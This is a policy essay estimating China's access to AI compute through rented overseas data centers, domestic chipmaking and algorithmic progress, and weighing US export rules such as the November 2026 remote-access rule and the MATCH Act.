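Southeast Asia is the center of this trade. The largest and most uncertain item in ChinaTalk's count is a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle. ByteDance also gets Nvidia chips through Aolani Cloud. Tencent and Alibaba have projects across the region, and INF Tech, a smaller Chinese company, also rents there.

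Loans give some idea of the scale. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relays a Bloomberg report on four loans totaling $7.8 billion for projects that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. If half of that money went to servers, it would buy about 220,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of Southeast Asian data center capacity at 32 to 63 percent. The range is presumably so wide because the share depends on what counts as a link.

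ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to computing power equal to a median of 1,026,000 H100 chips, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It assigned a range to each known cluster that Chinese companies use abroad, with narrower ranges where the number of chips is known. It then added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers, based partly on tender documents, and scaled the total up to allow for undiscovered rentals. It ran a simulation that drew values from these ranges many times.

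The figure for rented compute is the weakest in ChinaTalk's count because it relies on a guessed multiplier for undiscovered rentals. Nvidia and AMD publish accounts that help researchers estimate their sales to China, but cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. It knows even less about neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, though it heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking them for access.

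One cross-check comes from a companion article by Nick Corvino, who independently estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models and reached almost the same total of 2.8 million H100e. This supports the total much more than the rental figure. ChinaTalk's other sources add up to about 1.8 million, which leaves 1 million for rentals. If Corvino's estimate had been 20 percent lower, it would have left only about 420,000.

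The table adds ChinaTalk's low, middle and high estimates to the other 1.8 million and applies the earlier formula.

| Compute rented abroad | Share of China's total | Lead lost if G = 15 | Lead lost if G = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 H100e | 25% | 1.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 1,026,000 H100e | 36% | 2.0 months | 3.3 months |
| 1.8 million H100e | 50% | 3.1 months | 5.1 months |

### Training a model from another country

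These loss estimates assume that a rented chip is as useful as one in China. ChinaTalk questions this, arguing that Chinese developers probably can't use rented chips for large training runs because of latency, the delay as signals travel over the network. A reader commented on the article that latency is no obstacle, and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad probably matter more.

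Latency does not seem to prevent Chinese companies from training models in rented data centers abroad. Delays between chips that train a model together slow the training greatly, but the chips can all sit in the same building in Johor. Only the training data, the engineers' commands and the finished model have to cross the border. A signal takes 26 milliseconds or more to travel from Shenzhen to Singapore and back, which hardly matters to someone supervising a run that lasts for weeks. Sending 100 terabytes of training data over a 10-gigabit line takes less than a day. AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies have already used data centers in Thailand and Malaysia to train models.

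Latency would be a serious problem for a training run split between Malaysia and China. The size of the largest possible run therefore depends on the largest single site (or group of nearby sites) rather than on the full million H100e.

China's data restrictions may well limit what developers do abroad, but a developer could reduce the problem by splitting the training. For example, it could train a model in Malaysia on public text and code, copy it to China, and finish it there with data from Chinese users. The last stage usually needs far fewer chips. The restrictions would be a bigger problem for a company that wanted to serve its Chinese customers from abroad.

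### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also ended the AI diffusion rule, controls chips according to who will use them but still doesn't treat computing as an export. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that will provide a large volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

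"Large" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster, or about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, judges that this definition covers almost any AI data center. A cluster of 760 H100s is too small to train a frontier model, since at 40 percent of its peak speed it would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the AI diffusion rule.

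Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- Linked sites count together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system, so an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading one cluster over several connected buildings.
- A change of customers can require a license. If an operator imports chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to Tencent, it needs a license once it passes the limit.
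- Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."
- A foreign-made server gets no exemption on the grounds that its American parts are only a small share of its value.

BIS will review applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to most advanced chips going to China itself. It could therefore approve many rentals, perhaps requiring the operator to report how the customer uses the chips.

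The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS argues that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. That is true of the software, but the chips that run it can also train a language model. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, needs recommender systems and is probably one of the largest renters. Unless somebody checks how it uses the chips it rents, the exemption could become the easiest way around the rule.

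The same rule separately requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if BIS gets monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), but the exemption covers only this requirement. Oracle could bring chips to Johor for American customers without a license, but it would apparently need one to provide ByteDance with more than the limit.

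Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes the result as a two-tier system in which local operators have to wait for licenses while Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't. This gives the American companies a large commercial advantage. There is also a security reason for the difference, since Washington can demand records from an American company much more easily than from a Malaysian one.

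The rule also makes it harder to order chips from foreign factories through a front company. Factories and packaging firms already had to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer comes from a country covered by the license requirement, including Singapore and Malaysia. A front company like the one that ordered Huawei's chips from TSMC would have fewer countries to set up in.

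### Who the customer really is

Data centers now have to investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. They can easily identify a company with a registered Chinese parent, but it is much harder to recognize one that belongs on paper to a Singaporean businessman and rents chips for a developer in Hangzhou. The rule covers computing provided indirectly or on a Chinese company's behalf, so this arrangement would still need a license if it exceeded the limit, but an exporter who doesn't know about it may not be breaking the law.

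Resellers make it harder to know who is using the chips. A data center may rent its chips to a cloud company, which rents them to a reseller, which rents them to the developer. The Biden administration proposed a "know your customer" regulation for cloud providers in January 2024, and ChinaTalk wants Commerce to put one into effect. ChinaTalk also wants Nvidia to be required to tell the government who uses its chips in foreign-owned neoclouds in Southeast Asia.

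A provider can see how many chips a customer rents and how long they run without reading any of the customer's data. A new company that pays for 5,000 chips and runs them day and night for two months is probably training a large model, and the provider could then ask where its money comes from. Small rentals are much harder to tell apart from ordinary business.

A developer could exploit this by splitting its orders. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, it would have 7,000 chips, and no provider would exceed the limit unless it also had other Chinese customers. The chips would be too scattered to train one large model efficiently, but they would still work well for small experiments and for running many copies of a finished model, since each copy can work on its own. In a takeoff, those copies might be doing AI research. The limit therefore protects the bloc less against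 that use than against a large Chinese training run.

The rule largely doesn't apply to a data center that uses only Chinese chips, but this hardly matters while such chips are scarce, because a Chinese company doesn't gain any compute by moving a Huawei chip from Guangdong to Johor.

Data centers inside the United States are a more surprising gap. The rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk's estimate includes American data centers but doesn't give their share of the total. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department directly control remote use of chips, wherever they are. According to ChinaTalk, such a law, or mandatory reporting of Chinese customers, could help most with neoclouds, about which the least is known.

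A law would also give the controls a stronger legal basis. BIS now has to regulate rented computing through the chips that provide it, although it said for 17 years that its rules didn't cover the service. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable," and a company that lost a large contract might well challenge them in court.

### Penalties and early effects

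Violations carry the usual penalties of US export law. Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, lists civil fines of up to $374,474 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher, and up to 20 years in prison for criminal violations. BIS can also cut a company off from American exports. This threat may be the most effective against a foreign data center, which needs new chips to stay competitive. BIS warns that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

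Southeast Asian governments therefore have good reason to cooperate, and they have a lot of investment to protect. Malaysia alone attracted 123.5 billion ringgit for data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Huxiu reports that Malaysia is considering a law requiring data centers to disclose their operators and AI chip imports, and that Indonesia has promised to carry out the rule. Singapore said it was exploring "trusted access" for its own companies.

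Businesses reacted before BIS had punished anyone. By late November, the four loans for projects that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were delayed, under extra review or short of lenders, though Bloomberg reported no cancellations. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told its partners in the region it was temporarily suspending shipments. Both reactions mostly affect future data centers, and the chips Chinese companies already rent can keep running until at least February.

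If the rule eventually took away half of the million H100e, it would add about four weeks to the bloc's lead when G is 15, or six and a half weeks when G is 5. That is more than twice the gain from halving a year's smuggling. American companies might rent the chips instead, which would add a few more days. The gain would be smaller if BIS approved many licenses or if Chinese companies replaced the lost compute with smuggled or domestic chips.

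The new rule would have done more good if it had come sooner. AsiaOne reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies in the 18 months between when Commerce announced it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule and when the new rule came out.

A chip rented abroad is still less dangerous to the bloc than one in China, because the data center's operator can switch it off. Now that large rentals need a license, Washington has a way to press operators to do so in a takeoff. It would have to act before the customer finished training, because the trained model could be copied to China quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in about 13 minutes.

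## Restricting chipmaking tools and forecasting China's own chips

Washington can refuse a license for a chip sale or press a foreign data center to cut off a customer, but neither measure applies to chips that China makes itself. Once Chinese factories can supply as many good AI chips as Chinese developers want, controls on finished chips will hardly matter. How soon that happens depends largely on chipmaking tools and memory, which the bloc also restricts.

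### Making an AI chip without EUV

A chip factory, or fab, builds dozens of layers of circuitry on a silicon wafer 30 centimeters across and then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies. For most layers, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shines light through a patterned mask, and etches the pattern into the material below. The most advanced chips China makes on a large scale are "7-nanometer" class, a generation Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020.

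The contract chipmaker SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints the finest layers with DUV light in several rounds. It might print every second line, etch it, realign the wafer to within a few nanometers, and print the lines in between. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, notes that TSMC and Samsung made 7-nanometer chips this way before they switched to EUV.

A layer that needs four exposures takes about four times as much of the lithography machine's time as a layer that needs one, and the extra exposures also require more tools for etching and for depositing thin films. Each exposure is another chance to misalign the pattern or let in dust. If each extra exposure ruined 1 percent of the dies, 30 extra exposures would ruin about a quarter of them.

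The share of dies that work is called the yield. Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report that SMIC had raised its yield on Huawei's Ascend AI chips from 20 to 40 percent in a year, which halves the number of wafers needed for each good die. Large dies have the lowest yields, because a single defect can ruin the whole die. If defects are scattered evenly, then:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die.

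Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each. A yield of 40 percent implies about 0.14 defects per square centimeter. For the chip's successor, the Ascend 950, Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimeters, probably to improve the yield, according to Epoch AI. At the same defect rate, 58 percent of the smaller dies would work. About 143 of them fit on a wafer, compared with 80 of the larger dies, so the number of good dies per wafer would rise from 32 to 83.

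The 950 is weaker than the 910C as a result. Huawei rates the 950 at about a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, or half an H100e, while the 910C comes to about 0.8 H100e on paper. But McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs only 60 percent as well as an H100.

The working dies then need HBM. To make it, a manufacturer drills tiny holes through thin memory chips, fills the holes with metal, and stacks the chips. A packaging plant mounts the stacks and the processor dies close together on a shared base. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume.

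### Where the tool controls leak

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict many of the tools for these steps, but the restrictions have several gaps:

- ASML needs a license to ship its more advanced immersion DUV machines, which project light through a film of water to print finer detail, but can still sell China some older ones, according to van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*. One of the older models, the NXT:1980, is good enough for 7-nanometer chips.
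- American toolmakers can't service machines in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can.
- Chinese toolmakers can still buy many foreign components for their own machines.
- A blacklisted fab may have a neighbor that isn't on the list. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, describe two SMIC buildings joined by an automatic track that carries wafers between them. One was on the Entity List, while the other could import advanced tools because it officially made older kinds of chips.

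*Fab Whack-A-Mole* comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm that favors stricter controls. It recommends treating all fabs in China as interchangeable, since nobody can reliably check where a tool goes after it enters the country.

Advance notice also weakens tool controls. SemiAnalysis found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese fabs time to stockpile.

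The most consequential delay may have involved memory. BIS announced its HBM controls on December 2, 2024, but didn't require full compliance until the end of the month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), another SemiAnalysis report, estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between. A 910C uses about eight stacks, so this was enough for about 860,000 chips, or roughly 700,000 H100e. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's middle estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

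### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would close some of these gaps. It would write the existing tool controls into law and press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt equivalent ones. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to control their companies' tools directly, through the foreign direct product rule or similar powers. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), who sponsored the bill, says allies now provide tools and servicing that American companies are not allowed to provide.

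Lawmakers have softened the bill since then. It originally gave allies 150 days and prohibited servicing of the most important tools anywhere in China. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), proposed in June, would instead require a license for servicing, give allies 240 days, extendable by 60, and expire after five years. It would also bar Chinese toolmakers from buying American or allied components. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the version under negotiation in December went back to 150 days but kept the license for servicing.

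Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to put the MATCH Act in the annual defense bill. European governments were still trying to stop it. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden had backed the Netherlands at a meeting of trade ministers that week, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The EU's trade commissioner said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed." A few days after Scott agreed, Senator Ruben Gallego said the proposal was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

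The Dutch objection is partly about sovereignty and partly about money. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales. JP Morgan estimates that the bill would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

How much the bill would hurt Chinese fabs is uncertain. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time engineers at the fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts, and some experts think the tools would stop working within a year without these engineers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* doubts this, because most of them are Chinese and could go to work for the fabs. Parts would be a bigger problem. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser, and it is unclear whether the bill would stop the Japanese supplier Gigaphoton from delivering one or whether Beijing RSLaser could supply one instead. Chinese etching and deposition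 tools are already good enough, or nearly good enough, for advanced chips, though they are slower and scarcer. China has no adequate substitute for ASML's lithography machines.

A complete cutoff of servicing and parts would probably lower output and yields gradually rather than stop production. A license requirement would have a smaller effect, and how much smaller would depend on how many licenses BIS approved.

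The bill would also be slow to take effect. If it became law at the end of December 2026 and the allies used all 150 days, the new controls would begin at the end of May 2027. SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported by Tom's Hardware, so chips already in production when the controls began would keep coming out until early 2028.

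### Forecasting Huawei's output

A rough forecast of how many AI chips China can make starts with the processor dies:

chips per year = 12 × wafers per month × good dies per wafer / dies per chip

Memory sets a separate limit, equal to the number of HBM stacks available divided by the number each chip needs. Output can't exceed the lower of the two limits.

The number of wafers is in dispute. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometer-class or better chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a Nikkei report from February that China as a whole was making fewer than 20,000 a month and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. SMIC also uses some of its advanced capacity for phone processors.

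For memory, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. The table applies the forecast to the Ascend 950, which has two processor dies. The low case uses that memory figure and the old 20 percent yield on large dies, which corresponds to 54 good small dies per wafer. The other cases use the 40 percent yield and assume, for illustration, that China gets two or four times as much memory. All three cases assume eight stacks per chip, as in the 910C.

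| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month for AI chips | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Good dies per wafer | 54 | 83 | 83 |
| Chips the dies would allow | 1.6 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| HBM stacks a year | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million |
| Chips the memory would allow | 250,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
| Compute of those chips | 125,000 H100e | 250,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
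| Lead lost if G = 15 | 6 days | 12 days | 3 weeks |
| Lead lost if G = 5 | 10 days | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |

The lead figures show what one year's output would do when added to ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e for China.

Memory is the limit in all three cases, by a factor of at least six. SMIC could make the dies for 500,000 chips from about 1,000 wafers a month, so it hardly matters for now whether China has 20,000 or 45,000. The calculation leaves out packaging losses, but these would have to be enormous to change the result. The number of stacks per chip matters more, because if Huawei uses four larger stacks in each 950, the same number of stacks would supply twice as many chips.

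SemiAnalysis estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. Those 5 million would equal about 4 million H100e and shorten the bloc's lead by four months when G is 15, compared with 11 days for the 300,000. On these figures, the HBM shortage preserves about three and a half months of the lead, more than would be gained by stopping either all smuggling or all remote access. That probably overstates the effect of the controls. HBM is scarce everywhere, so even without controls Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia and Google for it, and a sudden jump to 5 million chips would have run into other bottlenecks.

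News from late 2026 confirms the shortage. Huawei raised the price of the Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) attributes this to the cost of HBM and reports similar increases at other Chinese chipmakers. 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, admitted in September that the company couldn't meet demand even inside China. Huawei also cut its largest planned system of linked next-generation chips from 15,488 chips to 4,096.

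At the same event, Huawei moved the launch of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters to early 2027 (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). A better processor can get more computation out of each stack of HBM, so China's total compute could grow somewhat faster than its HBM supply, even though an earlier launch doesn't create more memory.

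Huawei's expected revenue provides a rough check on the forecast. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. That would be about 320,000 chips if they all sold at the 950DT's price, or 640,000 at half that price. So Huawei has probably obtained more memory than SemiAnalysis expected, but not enough to make nearly as many chips as its supply of dies would allow.

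CXMT's expansion could loosen the memory limit. The company stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, when it expected to be put on the Entity List, and was still not on it in September 2025. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) expected the stock offering CXMT was preparing in June 2026 to be China's largest by a semiconductor company. CXMT could start about 250,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month in 2025, so converting even a small part of its lines to HBM would help Huawei a great deal. But the conversion takes new tools and a lot of practice, and controls on those tools could slow it.

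### The dies from Taiwan

Huawei's chip production in 2024 and 2025 is a poor guide to what China can make alone, because TSMC made many of the dies. Huawei hid that it was the customer by ordering them through other Chinese companies, including the chip designer Sophgo. In 2024, SemiAnalysis called the volume relatively low, but a year later it estimated the total at more than 2.9 million dies.

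That would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 chips were single-die 910Bs, and most of the 2025 chips were two-die 910Cs. Together they needed about 2 million dies, so TSMC alone could have supplied them all.

McGuire suspects TSMC may have supplied nearly all of the dies, because Huawei's first chips for 2026 are weaker than the 910C. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC was already making large numbers of dies in 2025, many of which sat unused for lack of memory. Huawei's switch to smaller dies fits McGuire's view slightly better, since a company that could make plenty of good large dies would have less reason to shrink them. But Huawei may have wanted to get more from each wafer. SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out by the middle of 2026, so Huawei's output in 2027 should show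 fairly clearly what SMIC can produce.

The loophole may not be completely closed. SemiAnalysis believes that in 2025 Huawei was still using shell companies to get TSMC to make processors and networking chips for its data centers. These aren't AI chips, but having TSMC make them leaves SMIC free to make more AI chips.

### A small output and a large market share

The published estimates of Huawei's output differ widely.

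| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (all of China) | 200,000 chips | – | – |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, generous case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Compute in McGuire's generous case, as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

McGuire calls 800,000 chips in 2025 a very aggressive assumption, but it matches SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's shipments. The assumption of 2 million in 2026 does seem generous, since there apparently wasn't enough memory for that many chips.

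Huawei's share falls in the generous case even though its output more than doubles in 2026 and doubles again in 2027. McGuire expects Nvidia to make 50 percent more chips each year and each generation to be much faster, while Huawei moves from the 910C to the weaker 950. By the second half of 2027, Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's. The early launch of the 960 would raise Huawei's share from 2 percent to 3 percent if half of its 4 million chips in 2027 were 960s and each did twice as much as a 950. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in production would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's total.

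TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. This gives a very different impression from McGuire's finding, but the two are compatible because McGuire compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide output, while TrendForce looks only at who supplies China. Washington and Beijing have kept most of Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Chinese companies have the market almost to themselves.

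McGuire's 4 percent for 2026 corresponds to about 1.3 million H100e. If that were 90 percent of the Chinese market, the whole market would be about 1.4 million H100e, less than 5 percent of Nvidia's output. This comparison is inexact because TrendForce also counts other Chinese chipmakers. Either way, a high domestic share shows only that Chinese companies have replaced Nvidia as the supplier, and the rising prices suggest that they can't supply as much as developers want.

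### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics of the controls argue, and CSIS agrees, that denying China foreign technology makes it build its own sooner. Huawei's spending fits this view. SemiAnalysis estimates that the company's network of fabs bought almost no foreign chipmaking tools in 2022 but $7.3 billion worth in 2024, which made Huawei the world's fourth-largest customer. Huawei also set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, which has raised $2.8 billion.

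ASML and Tokyo Electron make a similar argument against a ban on servicing. According to Rhodium Group, foreign toolmakers say that Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work and that the bloc would no longer see what happens inside Chinese fabs. Both points are plausible, though the toolmakers have a financial interest in making them, since ChinaTalk reports that servicing in China can bring in as much as 25 percent of a company's income.

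Supporters of the controls reply that China's drive for self-sufficiency predates them. Beijing set up a national fund to invest in chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rule. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC to win the market for simpler etching tools whatever the West does, because the state subsidizes them and pushes fabs to buy from them. Selling foreign tools to China can also help it copy them. Engineers often install a Chinese machine beside a foreign one, run the same experiments on both, and use the foreign machine's results to improve the Chinese one.

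The reply is right about the motive but doesn't show that the controls had no effect on the pace. A company that can buy from ASML has less reason to risk using an untested Chinese supplier, and a government spends more when it fears a cutoff. But much of Huawei's $7.3 billion went on foreign tools that it could buy only because the controls had gaps. Threatening to cut China off while still selling it the tools gives it both a reason to become independent and the means to do so.

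Whether the controls help the bloc also depends on when a takeoff happens. They reduce China's supply of chips at once, while new Chinese tools take years to reach mass production. Even if the controls bring forward China's independence in chipmaking by several years, they could still help the bloc if the takeoff comes before then, but they would do more harm than good if it comes later.

### Chip independence and the date of a takeoff

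China would be much closer to independence if it had its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

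ASML needed almost two decades to get from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to machines that fabs used for mass production. China should be faster, because it knows the technology works, has experienced engineers, and can study parts from older machines. But a fab needs many machines that run reliably around the clock, with extremely precise mirrors and light sources. If the first working chips came in 2030, large-scale production would probably not begin before the early or mid-2030s. China could make large numbers of 7-nanometer AI chips sooner with DUV machines, if it had the memory for them.

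In 2025, the AI Futures Project thought China might make significant numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s if the United States kept enforcing its controls poorly. Strict enforcement that also covered key equipment and components might delay independence until the late 2030s. These dates are judgments, not the result of a detailed model, and they predate the news of the prototype. Both are well after 2027, the year the group forecast in November 2026 for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers.

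Other forecasts are much later. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That milestone is harder to reach than the start of a takeoff, and AI has advanced a lot since the survey, so 2047 is best treated as a late date. The table uses 2032 and 2038 as examples of the AI Futures Project's two dates for independence.

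| Takeoff begins | Weak enforcement: independence in 2032 | Strict enforcement: independence in 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 years before independence | 11 years before |
| 2030 | 2 years before | 8 years before |
| 2035 | 3 years after | 3 years before |
| 2047 | 15 years after | 9 years after |

Stricter tool controls determine whether the takeoff begins before China can make its own advanced chips independently only if it begins between about 2032 and 2038. The controls could still matter in a takeoff that starts earlier but lasts into the 2030s, and China's independence will come gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that China would be in a strong position if rapid AI progress didn't come until the 2030s.

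For a takeoff in 2027 or 2028, HBM and the tools for making it matter more than lithography. SMIC can already make far more processor dies than Huawei has memory for, so a new ban on DUV machines would hardly change how many AI chips China finishes by then. Smuggled HBM or a quick expansion at CXMT could greatly increase that number.

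## Allowing for better algorithms and copied models

Effective compute depends on both hardware and algorithms, and chip controls restrict only the hardware. A Chinese developer that can't get more chips can still invent better algorithms, learn them from other people's papers, or copy a finished model.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a new training method needs to match an earlier result. The data are poor because few companies disclose their training compute and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold improvement a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3- to 60-fold.

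Much of this spread comes from measuring different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, finds about sixfold progress a year overall and ninefold among the most efficiently trained models. The 16- to 60-fold estimate in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* is for matching existing models, so it includes the benefits of copying. A commenter on that estimate pointed out that developers are also more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks, which would exaggerate the progress.

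Better data may account for more of the gain than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for newer recipes. A Chinese developer can download all of these collections. But Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and a follower would have to steal that data or extract some of its value from the finished models.

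### Improvements that need large training runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which inventions made training more efficient. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without various modern improvements. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

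They then compared designs at several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat the older LSTM by a wider margin the more compute both used. A 2022 rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text also mattered more in large runs. Extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, the gains were:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold |
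| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements studied | 2.6-fold |
| Together | about 3,360-fold |

A developer that used only 10^16 operations, which an H100 can perform in about ten seconds, would have gained 20-fold over the same period. If the gain rises steadily between these two scales, a developer with 11 times as much compute gains about 2.4 times as much from the same algorithms, so its advantage in effective compute is 26-fold. When G is 15, the earlier formula then gives a lead of about 14 months instead of 11.

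That estimate is probably too favorable to the bloc. It assumes that the leader's training runs are 11 times as large, but if they are only twice as large, the extra benefit is a factor of 1.3. The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so applying the results to frontier models requires an extreme extrapolation. Chinese developers also don't train tiny models, and DeepSeek used over 200 times the study's 2023 compute level for the model that made it famous.

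Inventing an algorithm may take much less compute than benefiting from it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that US chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

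The catalog leaves out failed experiments, many later tests at full scale, and whatever companies like OpenAI and Google keep secret. Hardware needs were also doubling every year, and on that trend the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s in 2028. Even ten times that many would be less than 1 percent of China's compute. But a developer that wanted AI researchers to run hundreds of such experiments at once would run short of compute.

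The Transformer is consistent with both studies. Its inventors trained the original on one machine with eight chips, but its advantage grew greatly with scale. A chip shortage seems to limit a follower's ability to use new ideas more than its ability to come up with them. If so, when a Chinese company publishes a good method, an American company with more compute may gain more from it than the Chinese company does.

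### DeepSeek's efficiency and its limits

DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that overcame the controls. In December 2024 it released V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In January 2025 it released R1, which it had trained to reason through problems by rewarding correct answers. *LLMs4All* (2025) describes R1's reasoning as on par with that of OpenAI's o1, released only months earlier.

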